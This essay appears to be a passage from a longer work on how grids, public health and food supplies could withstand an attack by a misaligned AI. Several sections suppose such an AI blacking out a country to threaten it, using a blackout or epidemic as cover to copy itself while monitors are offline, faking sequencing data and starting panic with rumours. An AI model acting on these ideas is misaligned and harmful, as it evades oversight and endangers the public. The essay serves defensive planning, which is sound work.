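Spain's operators could trust most of the data on their screens, and nobody attacked the equipment they restored. DARPA's RADICS programme, which ran from 2016 to 2020, tested restoration without either advantage. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes a chain of miniature substations that researchers built on Plum Island in New York. Volunteers from real utilities had to carry power along the crank path to a "critical asset" while a red team attacked the equipment. In 2018 the US Department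 of Energy joined in with Liberty Eclipse, its own exercise on recovering from a cyberattack.

The programme manager, Walter Weiss, gave an example of the damage false information can do. If a screen shows that a substation has power when it doesn't, nobody tries to restore it, and a whole area may stay dark. So the researchers built tools that don't rely on the grid's own reports. One sensor used radio emissions picked up at a distance to check whether a controller was running its normal software. Other tools gave responders a separate emergency network or checked equipment for changed settings.

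The seventh and last exercise, in October 2020, lasted five days and involved three utilities that had to feed power to one another. Utility staff and the National Guard now ran the tools, which researchers had run in earlier exercises. That is an achievement, since many research tools are too awkward for anyone but their inventors to use. But DARPA's account doesn't include restoration times or how often the red team undid the work. The attackers were human, and the defenders knew they were coming. DARPA also acknowledged that responders still had no good way to inspect an infected grid device, so a crew might reconnect one that was still compromised.

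An attacker who can undo a restart doesn't need to succeed very often. Suppose restoring a grid takes n hours of uninterrupted work, and in each hour there is a probability q that the attacker knocks everything back to zero. The expected time to finish is

[(1 − q)^(−n) − 1] / q

The table compares a grid that takes 15 hours to restore in one piece with an island that takes five.

| Chance of a setback each hour | Whole grid, 15 hours of work | One island, 5 hours of work |
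|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| 10% | 39 hours | 7 hours |
| 20% | 137 hours, or nearly 6 days | 10 hours |
| 30% | 699 hours, or about 29 days | 16 hours |

At 20%, the whole grid takes nine times as long to restart as it would without an attacker, but the island takes only twice as long. Islands have this advantage only if a setback in one doesn't spread to the others, so operators under attack should probably join them later than after an accident. Each island would then serve fewer customers for longer. If the attacker can hit every island at once through the same control software, dividing the grid helps much less.

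The panel recommends 24 hours of communications, which would have covered Spain's restart with more than eight hours to spare. In this model, a 10% chance of a setback each hour is enough to use up that margin. The batteries that power a substation's switches and protective equipment also run down, often within a day, and crews then have to bring in power before they can use the substation.

### Switching by hand in Ukraine

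Real attacks on power grids have so far caused short blackouts. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours, although the control systems took much longer to repair. In December 2016, an attack on a substation near Kyiv blacked out part of the capital for about an hour, and staff again restored power by hand. Joe Slowik of Dragos later argued that the 2016 attackers had hoped to cause physical damage during the recovery, which they failed to do.

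Manual switching, like unplugging a cable, is a strong defence because better hacking skills don't help an attacker control a switch that a crew works by hand. But it is slow on a large scale. During the Iberian blackout, e-distribución had about 750 people in the field and carried out around 25,500 operations. Without any remote control, each person would have had to perform 34 on average. If each operation took half an hour including the drive, that would mean 17 hours of work without a break, and probably longer, since crews often work in pairs and traffic lights are out in a blackout.

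The Ukrainian attackers also hit only a small part of the country, so crews could reconnect customers to a grid that was still running, which is far easier than a black start. An AI that attacked hundreds of substations at the same time would stretch the crews much further, and it could also attack the phones they use to coordinate.

### Many small generators in Poland

A country with thousands of wind and solar plants might be safer than one with a dozen large power stations, because losing any one plant matters little. An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 partly tested this. The attackers disrupted about 30 wind and solar sites and damaged some of their control equipment. Grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating and no customers lost power. The attackers also got into a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people, but did not interrupt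 the heat supply.

The result is encouraging because each site had enough local control to keep running without constant instructions, much like a water plant that can isolate itself. But the attackers reached around 30 sites in one operation, and separate ownership did little to prevent that. They may also have done less damage than they could have, so the absence of a blackout is weak evidence that the grid would withstand a more determined attacker.

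The 2.5 GW lost in Iberia came mostly from many separate wind and solar plants and was only about 8% of what Spain was generating. The plants went offline within seconds of each other because they responded to the same high voltage in similar ways. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that many rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose, although they belonged to thousands of different households and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

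The number of generators is a poor measure of safety. If one manufacturer can update a million inverters over the internet, an attacker who takes over its update service can control them all like a single very large power station. Microgrids are also exposed to this kind of common-cause failure. A hundred hospital microgrids from the same vendor may survive any storm, but a single attack could disable them all. Buyers can reduce the risk by using several vendors, refusing permanent remote access and insisting on a way to start and run the generator by hand.

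### What a restart can't replace

A black start can reconnect only equipment that still works, and the most worrying equipment to lose is the largest transformers. These change the voltage between power stations, transmission lines and cities. They often weigh more than 100 tonnes and are usually built to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more for one. A utility that loses four and has five suitable spares may recover in weeks, with most of that time spent moving and installing the spares. If it loses fifteen, it has to manage without ten for years or borrow from neighbours who may also be short of them.

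Grids can often work around the loss of a few transformers. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Operators rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, and repairs took 27 days. No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large grid transformer, and physical protection on the equipment makes such destruction harder.

Regions that lose transformers would have to operate as islands for months while they wait for replacements. A region with local power stations could serve its most important customers during that time, but a city that imports nearly all its electricity would have very little to distribute. Building spare transformers to a few standard designs would help both, even if the spares were less efficient than the originals. Governments would have to pay for equipment that might sit unused for decades.

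Fuel imposes a shorter limit. A hospital with four days of diesel can easily outlast a blackout like the Iberian one, but after four days it needs deliveries, and fuel depots and filling stations need electricity for their pumps. Gas-fired power stations depend on pipelines whose compressors may also run on electricity. Grid planners can break these loops by supplying the depots and compressors early in a restart, if they already know where these are. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), an update from the Portuguese grid operator on the day of the blackout, lists hospitals, security forces, airports and railways as the operator's priorities. Those priorities are sensible for a 12-hour blackout, but in a two-week one, fuel depots and waterworks would need to be near the top of the list.

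Telecoms and electricity also depend on each other. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries for a few hours, but grid crews need to talk for as long as the restart takes. In Iberia the transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some distributors and generators failed, so a control room could be ready to send power to a plant it couldn't contact. Dedicated radios and satellite phones would solve most of this after an accident, but they are less reliable if an AI can imitate a colleague's voice and order someone to close the wrong switch.

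### What an attacker gains from a blackout

An AI trying to defeat a country by destroying its power supply gains much less if the grid can restart. A half-day blackout kills some people and is expensive, but governments and armies survive it. The AI would have to prevent recovery for weeks, either by wrecking equipment that takes years to replace or by repeatedly undoing the restart. Islands and manual switching make it much harder to keep undoing the restart, but only spare equipment and physical protection do much against the wrecking of equipment.

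Threats lose force more slowly, because a government will refuse a demand only if it believes it can restart the grid. Spain and Portugal now have evidence that they can recover from an accidental collapse, but no country has shown that it can black-start its whole grid while an intruder is trying to stop it. Public exercises like those on Plum Island could build some confidence, though a failed exercise would reduce it. Until governments have that confidence, an AI that has blacked out a country once can credibly threaten to do it every night, even if the country can survive each blackout.

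The ability to restart a grid hardly matters against an attacker that only wants a blackout as cover. The accidental Iberian blackout stopped trains and traffic lights, cut internet traffic to 17% of normal in places and kept officials busy until the next morning, far longer than the six hours of confusion an AI might need to copy itself elsewhere. Data centres with their own generators would have kept running throughout, so a blackout may disable the people watching an AI before it disables the AI. Backup power for monitoring teams, and a rule that AI systems lose network access when their monitors go offline, would address this more cheaply than a faster black start.

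Like food and medicine reserves, the ability to restart a grid also makes it easier for leaders to order a shutdown. With working islands, they could disconnect a region's data centres and keep its hospitals and waterworks supplied, instead of having to cut power to the whole region or leave it all on. Operators would need to be able to do this by hand, since the AI they are trying to stop may be in the control system.

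## Protection that works against unknown pathogens

Closing a switch by hand or running an isolated water plant requires staff to come to work. A deadly epidemic could keep staff away from every plant at once, by killing them or frightening them into staying home. Almost every fallback that relies on people is therefore vulnerable to this common-cause failure.

Pathogen-agnostic defence is protection that works without knowing which pathogen is spreading. A good filter removes particles from the air whatever microbe they carry. A vaccine has to match its target, so researchers can't begin developing one until someone has identified the pathogen, and then they have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, point out that COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people. The US government wants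 to have vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, but the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans in 100 days.

Governments could develop drugs and vaccines in advance for a list of likely threats. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grant-making at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks this suits natural outbreaks but would fail against a determined adversary, who can use a pathogen that isn't on the list. In *The Four Pillars* (2025), he proposes relying first on physical defences, because any pathogen has to enter a body to do harm and spread to cause a catastrophe.

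### How far transmission has to fall

The basic reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. If defences block a share b of transmission, each case leads to R × (1 − b) new ones. The epidemic shrinks only if that product is below 1, so b must exceed 1 − 1/R. If R is 6, defences must block more than 83% of transmission.

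Several measures can achieve that together. Two independent layers that each block 60% of transmission let through 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. This lowers a reproduction number of 6 to 6 × 0.16 = 0.96, so the epidemic shrinks. If the reproduction number is 10, the same two layers lower it only to 1.6, and 100 cases grow to about 11,000 after ten rounds of infection. Adding a third independent layer that blocks 40% would bring the number back to 0.96.

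A value of 0.96 is still a poor result because new cases take 17 rounds of infection to halve, or about twelve weeks if each round lasts five days.

The layers also have to be independent. Suppose each of two layers blocks 60% of transmission because 60% of people use it perfectly. If the same people use both, the other 40% have no protection, and a reproduction number of 6 falls only to 2.4.

### Respirators and the problem of fit

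A respirator seals against the face so that the wearer breathes through a filter. The most familiar type is the disposable N95. An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters, and a powered respirator uses a battery-driven fan to push clean air to the face. Engineers compare respirators by protection factor, the factor by which each one reduces the particles the wearer inhales.

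The table uses Snyder-Beattie's protection factors and prices. The last column illustrates what each factor would mean for someone who works 130 shifts in six months and would have a 5% chance of infection per shift without protection. It assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the particles inhaled and that the worker is safe at all other times.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Chance of infection in six months |
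|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | Over 99% |
| Disposable N95 | 10 to 100 | $0.50 to $1 | 48% to 6% |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | $20 to $80 | 6% to under 1% |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | Under 0.1% |

Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric half-mask as the best compromise between protection and cost. Gopal and colleagues disagree, citing measurements in which N95s blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57–86% when worn loosely. These are protection factors of about 5 to 10 and 2 to 7, at or below the bottom of Snyder-Beattie's range. They also say that most users wouldn't get even a protection factor of 10 from an elastomeric respirator without a fit test to check that the model seals on their face. Nobody could test tens of millions of workers in the first days of an epidemic.

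The disagreement is more about leaks than filters. If 1% of the air leaks in around the edge of the mask, the protection factor can't exceed 100, however good the filter is. If 10% leaks in, the limit is 10, and about half the workers in the example catch the disease within six months. Snyder-Beattie replies, in effect, that people who expect infection to kill them will wear the equipment as well as they can. That is probably true, but a mask that doesn't fit the wearer's face will leak however carefully they wear it. The estimate for elastomeric masks is therefore the least certain number in the plan. It would be cheap to check by giving masks to a few thousand untrained workers and measuring the leaks.

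Powered respirators avoid inward leaks because air flows out through any gaps. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) calls for an improved version that is comfortable enough to wear all day and protects an untrained person even when they lift the edge to adjust it. Gopal and colleagues set a target price of about $200. At that price, equipping 50 million workers would cost $10 billion, compared with $2 billion for half-masks at $40. Governments could buy half-masks for most people and powered respirators for those whose masks leak, although powered respirators depend on the grid for charging.

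A mask protects more if it filters both incoming and outgoing air. If everyone wears one with a protection factor of 100, filtering in both directions reduces exposure 10,000-fold. Older elastomeric masks let exhaled air out unfiltered, but newer models filter it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

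People take their masks off to eat and sleep. If 30% of transmission happens at home among people without masks, even perfect masks everywhere else would only reduce a reproduction number of 6 to 1.8, so the epidemic would still grow. Respirators can keep workers alive and working during an epidemic, but ending one also requires physical distancing or safer indoor air.

### Nine billion masks

If 50 million US workers each use one disposable mask a day for 180 days, they need 9 billion masks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022. That is 6% of the masks needed, or less than 11 days' supply.

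Workers can make disposable N95s last longer by reusing them, but reused N95s often start to leak. Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues modelled the use of one to five masks per worker per week in *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States* (2022). At two a week, the 50 million workers would need about 2.6 billion masks, nearly five times the reserve.

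Fifty million reusable masks at $20 to $40 each would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The same money would buy those workers a $1 disposable mask each day for only 20 to 40 days. Snyder-Beattie says a set of filters can last the whole six months. In storage, the masks often last ten years and the filters five, so a government would need to replace the filters twice as often as the masks. The reserve would take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space needed for the equivalent N95s.

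Plans to buy them have been tiny. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended a first federal purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, enough for one in 250 of those workers. The center's later brief, *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025), was still arguing for including them in the national stockpile, where most respirators are disposable. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* suggests a two- to three-year campaign to persuade a single government to stockpile enough to protect critical workers through a six-month worst case.

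A reserve of respirators also has to work when it is needed. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) summarises the steps for checking old stock that NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute, published in November 2026. Managers pull 40 units at random from each production lot and put them through three laboratory tests. If a tenth of a lot is defective, the sample will contain at least one bad unit 98.5% of the time. This is a good check for ageing rubber and widespread sabotage, provided the attacker can't choose the sample or edit the results.

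Regulation also causes delay. US employers who hand out elastomeric masks normally have to run a full respiratory protection programme, including medical evaluations. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) describes a proposal to drop those evaluations for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators. Extending this exemption to elastomeric masks in an emergency would cost almost nothing, but officials need to write it beforehand.

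### Who has to keep working

The plan for these masks has changed little since 2022. Essential workers get the best protection on the first day, everyone else stays at home, and society keeps functioning until better equipment or a treatment is available or infections stop. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, put the share of Americans who supply food, water, energy and policing at 4.6%. Adding healthcare and critical manufacturing raised the figure to just over 10%.

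Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues turned this into an order of priority. Primary workers supply food, water, power and law enforcement, or make more protective equipment. Secondary workers repair machines and make the parts that the primary sectors will run out of within weeks or months. Healthcare workers come third if equipment is short, because a society can survive longer without hospitals than without water. This harsh ranking may backfire, since a power worker who knows that no hospital is open has one more reason to stay at home.

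They also look for ways to reduce the number of masks needed. Someone who works alone and stays out of rooms that others have used in the past four to six hours may not need one. Remote operation exposes fewer workers to infection but makes a utility more vulnerable to hackers. A utility that has isolated its controls from the network needs workers on site, and therefore more masks than one that runs everything remotely.

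Estimates of how many Americans are essential workers differ by a factor of seven. The table shows how long the 2022 reserve would last if each worker used one mask a day, assuming a US population of 335 million.

| Estimate | Workers | Days of N95s |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie, lower figure | 12 million | 45 |
| Esvelt, food, water, energy and policing | 15 million | 35 |
| Esvelt, with healthcare and critical manufacturing | 34 million | 16 |
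| Snyder-Beattie, upper figure | 45 million | 12 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 50 million | 11 |
| Fechter-Leggett and colleagues, healthcare excluded | 85 million | 6 |

The largest figure for essential workers includes teachers, clergy and 15.6 million sales workers, many of whom could stay at home in a lethal epidemic. But a short list is also risky, because planners may not realize a job is essential until nobody is doing it.

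Snyder-Beattie's version is the most specific about cost and timing. He wants most of the world's critical workers to have access to an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours of an emergency. He thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each, which is well below usual prices. He expects the early stages to cost less than $1 billion with detection and protection for buildings included. According to 80,000 Hours, his team believes the whole plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes. The team funds this work, and its estimate is a judgment that no experiment has tested.

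The 24-hour target is hard to meet from a few central warehouses, which an attacker could also burn down or block. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that employers keep one reusable mask on site for each critical worker. Each mask is about the size of a large coffee mug. An AI can't easily destroy masks stored in a hundred thousand different cupboards, but it could exploit a fault in a mask model that most of them contain, so buyers should use several manufacturers.

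None of this helps if workers don't trust the masks. Gopal and colleagues warn that essential services could collapse even when the risk of infection is low, because people act on the risk they perceive. A US government plan projects that 40% of staff could be absent in an extreme pandemic. A persuasive AI could raise that figure by inventing stories of masked workers who infected their children, perhaps even if the pathogen were not very dangerous.

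### Cleaning the air in buildings

Air cleaning protects people who have taken no precautions. Ventilation replaces indoor air and filtration removes particles from it, and engineers measure both in air changes per hour. The concentration of germs in a well-mixed room is inversely proportional to the total rate. If a room has two air changes an hour and a filter adds four, the concentration falls to a third. Reducing it to a tenth of its original level would take a total of 20 air changes an hour, roughly what an airliner has, and moving that much air is noisy. Filters also do little to protect people from the breath of someone speaking half a metre away.

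Trials of air filters in care homes have been disappointing so far. British researchers put HEPA filters, which remove nearly all fine particles, in 48 homes and found no reduction in winter respiratory infections compared with 47 other homes. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* explains why the result is weak evidence against filtration. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly used the quietest setting. Two outside experts calculated that the devices gave one or two air changes an hour, but US guidance recommends five.

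In a room that already gets two air changes an hour, a filter that adds 1.5 more but runs only a fifth of the time removes about 9% of the germs people would otherwise breathe in. The trial is therefore better evidence about how people use filters than about how well filters work. People would presumably leave them on in a lethal epidemic, but they would have no reason to in an undetected one.

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes. Older lamps use wavelengths that harm skin and eyes, so installers point them at the ceiling and rely on air currents to carry germs through the beam. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, tested such lamps in the common areas of Australian care homes. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports the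 main result as 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference that chance could explain. A later analysis of the whole period found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Facilities Dive reports that Michael Klompas of Harvard concluded that the evidence so far shows a limited impact.

Cutting transmission by 9% would lower a reproduction number of 6 only to about 5.5. Residents spend much of the day in bedrooms without lamps, so the trial doesn't show what lamps in every room would do.

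Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of about 200 to 235 nanometres, could treat the whole room. Proteins in the outer layer of skin and in the tear film absorb it before it reaches living cells. Esvelt reports that a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) at 222 nanometres removes about 90% of infectious microbes. Safety limits determine how quickly a lamp can deliver that dose. An international body allows people 23 mJ/cm² a day, so each 90% reduction takes 21 to 42 minutes if the exposure is spread over eight hours. An American body allows 478 mJ/cm² on skin, which cuts the time to one or two minutes. Neither is fast enough to clean the air between two people who are talking. Doing that in a second or two would take about 28,800 mJ/cm² over a working day, 60 times the American limit, and nobody has shown that such a dose is safe over the long term. Esvelt doubts that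 current lamps could contain something as contagious as measles.

The first results for far-UVC lamps in care homes are hard to believe as they stand. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Danish homes without lamps with one that had them in common rooms and one that had them in bedrooms as well. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but only 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, and the second result is compatible with no effect. If the lamps had caused the whole difference, the home with more of them should have had fewer infections than the other. The researchers didn't assign homes at random, and one author works for the lamps' manufacturer. They call the findings preliminary and ask for a randomised trial.

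Two randomised trials should be more informative. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that placed 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes, with filters hidden inside some so that neither staff nor residents could tell which were working. *Far UVC Light Devices in Long Term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections* describes a Canadian trial of far-ultraviolet lamps, which inactivated 90% of human coronaviruses in eight minutes in preliminary work.

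Glycol vapour may be the fastest of these measures to deploy. Triethylene glycol is an industrial chemical, and small amounts of its vapour appear to kill microbes in the air and on surfaces. Snyder-Beattie says the United States makes enough each year to continuously treat all its industrial floor space and some homes. He considers the vapour very safe to breathe but wants more studies of its safety and effectiveness. It would be unwise to rely on it in an emergency before trials show that it prevents infections in occupied buildings.

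Lamps, fans and vaporisers all stop working in a blackout. An attacker who can cut the power during an epidemic can therefore disable all three at once, but unpowered respirators will still work.

### Noticing an outbreak before people fall ill

People don't wear masks until someone warns them of an outbreak. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised it, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. Gopal and colleagues fear an airborne disease with a similar delay, which could infect most people before anyone noticed.

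One proposal is to detect new pathogens by their spread instead of by symptoms. In metagenomic sequencing, laboratories read fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from airports and aircraft. Computers then search for any sequence that becomes steadily more common across many sites. This could reveal a pathogen that is missing from lists of known dangerous sequences, because anything that causes a pandemic has to multiply.

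Snyder-Beattie wants a new pathogen to be detected at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the system has to detect the pathogen when about 0.1% of people, or 8 million worldwide, have had it. If infections double every two days, the threshold falls to about 0.003%, so the system has to be about thirty times as sensitive. He estimates that a first version would cost less than $100 million a year.

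A month of warning is useful only if people act on it. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected leaders would order costly restrictions while nobody is in hospital. They suggest recruiting respected scientists and doctors in advance who could assess a threat within days. The warning would also be more believable if armed forces began protecting their own personnel.

Tampering with the computers that analyse sequencing data would be easier for a misaligned AI than hiding a pathogen from the sequencers. It could delete a growing signal or invent one. Laboratories can guard against both by freezing part of every sample and having a second group, with its own machines and software, try to reproduce any surprising result.

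### When the outbreak is deliberate

Most of these measures work well against several pathogens at once. Vaccine developers would need a separate product for each pathogen, whereas the same respirator or lamp works against all of them. Outbreaks that begin in many places also leave less time to respond, so equipment already in the workplace is more useful.

The main difficulty with repeated attacks is how long people must stay protected. If danger lasts 18 months, the 50 million workers need 27 billion disposable masks, or one reusable mask and three sets of filters each. The reusable masks would last, but Gopal and colleagues report that over 90% of people who wear tight masks for long periods get skin reactions or headaches. Households would also have to stay home for much longer than their food lasts.

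Pathogens can also spread by routes other than air. Snyder-Beattie regards the lungs as the weakest point, because people can't stop breathing and because rich countries have largely closed off routes such as dirty water. But keeping those routes closed depends on working infrastructure. If a waterworks loses its chlorine supply or power, disease can spread through the water, which respirators don't prevent, so protecting water plants is also part of disease control. Pathogens carried by insects would require other measures.

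Mirror bacteria are the hardest case. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them. Snyder-Beattie's worst case is an organism that survives in soil and dust and spreads across the world within several months.

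Several of the defences weaken in that case. When the source is soil rather than a person, only the wearer's mask filters the air, so protection falls from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Keeping people apart doesn't make a home safe if the dust outside is infectious. Snyder-Beattie therefore suggests better masks and "biohardening", which means turning ordinary buildings into clean rooms. A household might make a filter out of insulation and use the furnace fan to push air through it, so that air leaks out of the house instead of in. He wants randomly chosen people to be able to cut contamination by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 within two weeks, though he calls the do-it-yourself version speculative. Finland and Switzerland have suitable shelters for their people, but those cover only about 0.2% of humanity.

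Unlike people, crops can't take shelter. In the exchange with Ryan Greenblatt described earlier, Boaz Barak suggested that governments could confine people to their homes and hand out gas masks while experts found a solution. Greenblatt answered that this would help little against mirror bacteria and might make matters worse. He thought mirror-image antibiotics could keep people alive for a while, but saw no way to protect most large plants. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie attributes less than 5% of biological risk to attacks on agriculture, which suggests that protecting people should come first. But that estimate sorts attacks by target, and a mirror bacterium might spread from one target to another.

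Greenblatt's argument is the stronger one, because all the proposed defences protect people indoors and would leave crops such as wheat exposed. Food reserves would only postpone the problem. Prevention is therefore worth far more against this threat than harm tolerance. A misaligned AI wouldn't follow the scientists' appeal, but if researchers do, it will have less published work to build on.

### Killing, threatening and distracting

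A pathogen is an unusually one-sided weapon for an AI because the AI can't catch it. But the AI's computers need electricity and repairs, so an AI without enough robots to do this work would harm itself by killing the people who do it. This dependence is also awkward for defenders, because a plan that keeps power workers healthy also keeps the AI's data centres running unless leaders order a shutdown.

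If an attacker tries to win by causing mass death, reusable respirators probably reduce the attacker's leverage more per dollar than any measure discussed so far. They might keep most power stations and barracks staffed through an epidemic that would otherwise have emptied them. They protect much less if they fit poorly, if people don't notice the disease, or if people mostly catch it from sources other than each other. They may only delay collapse in the case of mirror bacteria.

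Threats are harder to counter than attacks. A government can show its citizens a mask that stops particles, but it can't prove in advance that the country would survive every possible disease. Sequencing helps somewhat against bluffs. If an AI announces that a silent infection has been spreading for months and a trusted sequencing network finds nothing spreading, officials have a reason to wait before they concede.

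Respirators help least against an AI that uses an epidemic as cover, because even a well-managed outbreak would occupy governments for months, and people confined to their homes would do more of their work and shopping through networks the AI may control. None of these lists of essential workers names the staff who monitor AI systems and can switch off data centres, though adding them would take a few thousand masks.

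## Stockpiles, emergency food and refuges

A power worker with a good respirator still needs food, and some workers need medicine every day. A stockpile can supply both for a while if deliveries stop. Planners measure it in time:

days of cover = stock ÷ daily use

The stock prevents a shortage only if production or deliveries resume before it runs out.

### Rationing early and late

Suppose a region has 900,000 daily doses of a heart medicine and uses 10,000 a day, which gives it 90 days of cover. An attack then stops the only factory, and repairs take 120 days. If nobody rations the medicine, patients have none for the last 30 days. If pharmacies ration it from the start, they can supply 75% of normal use throughout. With C days of cover, a repair that takes R days and rationing that begins after t days, the share of normal use that the remaining stock can support is

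(C − t) / (R − t)

| Rationing begins | Share of normal use until the factory restarts |
|---|---|
| At once | 75% |
| After 30 days | 67% |
| After 60 days | 50% |
| After 80 days | 25% |

An attacker could falsify the factory's delivery forecasts so that nobody rations for 60 days. Patients would then be on a 50% ration, the same as if the attacker had destroyed a third of the stock on the first day.

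Even a small second factory helps a great deal. If it can make half of what the region uses, the stock lasts twice as long, 180 days, which is longer than the repair takes. Panic buying, which a persuasive AI could start with a rumour, drains the stock faster. If sales double for the first 30 days, pharmacies then have only 30 days of cover left, although much of the medicine they sold is still in people's cupboards.

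Cutting everyone's dose equally is also a poor way to ration many medicines. Half a course of antibiotics may cure nobody, and a person with type 1 diabetes can't live on a quarter of the usual insulin. Doctors would have to decide who gets a full supply, preferably using rules they agreed on beforehand.

### Farming without industry

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 estimate that the world's food stocks would feed everyone for about six months. But an attack on industry wouldn't stop all farming, so the stocks would only have to cover the gap between what people eat and what farms still produce.

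Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated that gap for a worldwide loss of electricity and most industry. The causes they consider include a globally coordinated cyberattack, solar storms and an extreme pandemic. They fitted a statistical model to crop yields around the world, using data on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, then took away the inputs that depend on industry. In their scenario, farmers still have fuel and roughly a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides in the first year. After that, they have none of these and use cattle to pull ploughs.

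| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Modern records contain nothing comparable. In *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) found that global crop production rarely fell by more than 5% between 1961 and 2023.

The first-year figures depend on strict fuel rationing. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's diesel stocks are equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil, and that farms use the equivalent of 111 million tonnes a year. The stocks would last about 16 months if only farms used them, but less than six weeks at the world's normal rate of about 28 million barrels a day. Governments would therefore have to cut off diesel to nearly everyone except farmers within days, without working payment systems or, in many places,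 phones.

The model is probably too optimistic. It leaves out the contribution of modern seed varieties, and it assumes that lorries can still deliver some supplies to farms and food to cities. It also had trouble reproducing low yields in today's data, although its main purpose is to predict low yields.

A smaller harvest can still feed many people if they eat more of it directly. García Martínez and colleagues cite figures showing that about 36% of the world's crop calories go to animals and another 9% to uses such as biofuel. If people ate those crops themselves, the food supply would rise by about 70%. A harvest 45% below normal could then provide 0.55 × 1.7, or about 94%, of the calories people get today. This is an upper limit, because reaching it would require moving the animal feed to cities and persuading farmers to slaughter most of their livestock.

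Crops grown for biofuel may be the cheapest food reserve. In 2022 the United States turned enough corn into fuel to meet the calorie needs of about 600 million people. Many countries require a fixed amount of biofuel whatever the harvest. A law that suspended this requirement in an emergency would free the crops for food, creating what García Martínez and colleagues call a "virtual stock". Because this stock isn't kept in a warehouse, an attacker couldn't burn it down.

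### When exporters stop selling

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled how yield losses would reduce trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice. In the model, an exporter whose yield falls by 30% sells 30% less to each customer. After a worldwide loss of infrastructure, most countries lose 25–50% of their imports of these crops. They lose 50–100% after a nuclear war that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, because the resulting cold does the most damage in northern countries, including major exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia. If both disasters happen together, many countries lose 70–100%.

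Jehn and colleagues describe their results as a minimum because they left out export bans and the loss of transport. Export bans could matter more than the fall in yields. Suppose a country grows 60% of its food and imports 40%, and yields fall by 40% everywhere. If exporters share the loss with their customers, the country has 60% of its normal supply (36% grown at home and 24% imported), but it has only 36% if they ban exports to feed their own people first.

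Food trade is vulnerable to targeted attack in the same way as the networks that Albert and colleagues simulated. When Jehn and colleagues removed countries at random, the trade network lost stability slowly, but it collapsed after they removed 10–20% of the most active exporters. An AI might get a similar result without damaging any crops, by disabling grain terminals and port software in a few countries.

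### Food without crops

In *Feeding Everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) concluded that humanity could feed itself for five years if a catastrophe ended ordinary farming by killing crops or blocking sunlight. People would eat mushrooms, leaves, bacteria grown on methane, and animals fed on partly decomposed wood. The estimate assumes that most infrastructure survives and that countries keep cooperating and trading. A sequel, *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured*, finds that everyone could still eat if industry were lost too, given a little preparation.

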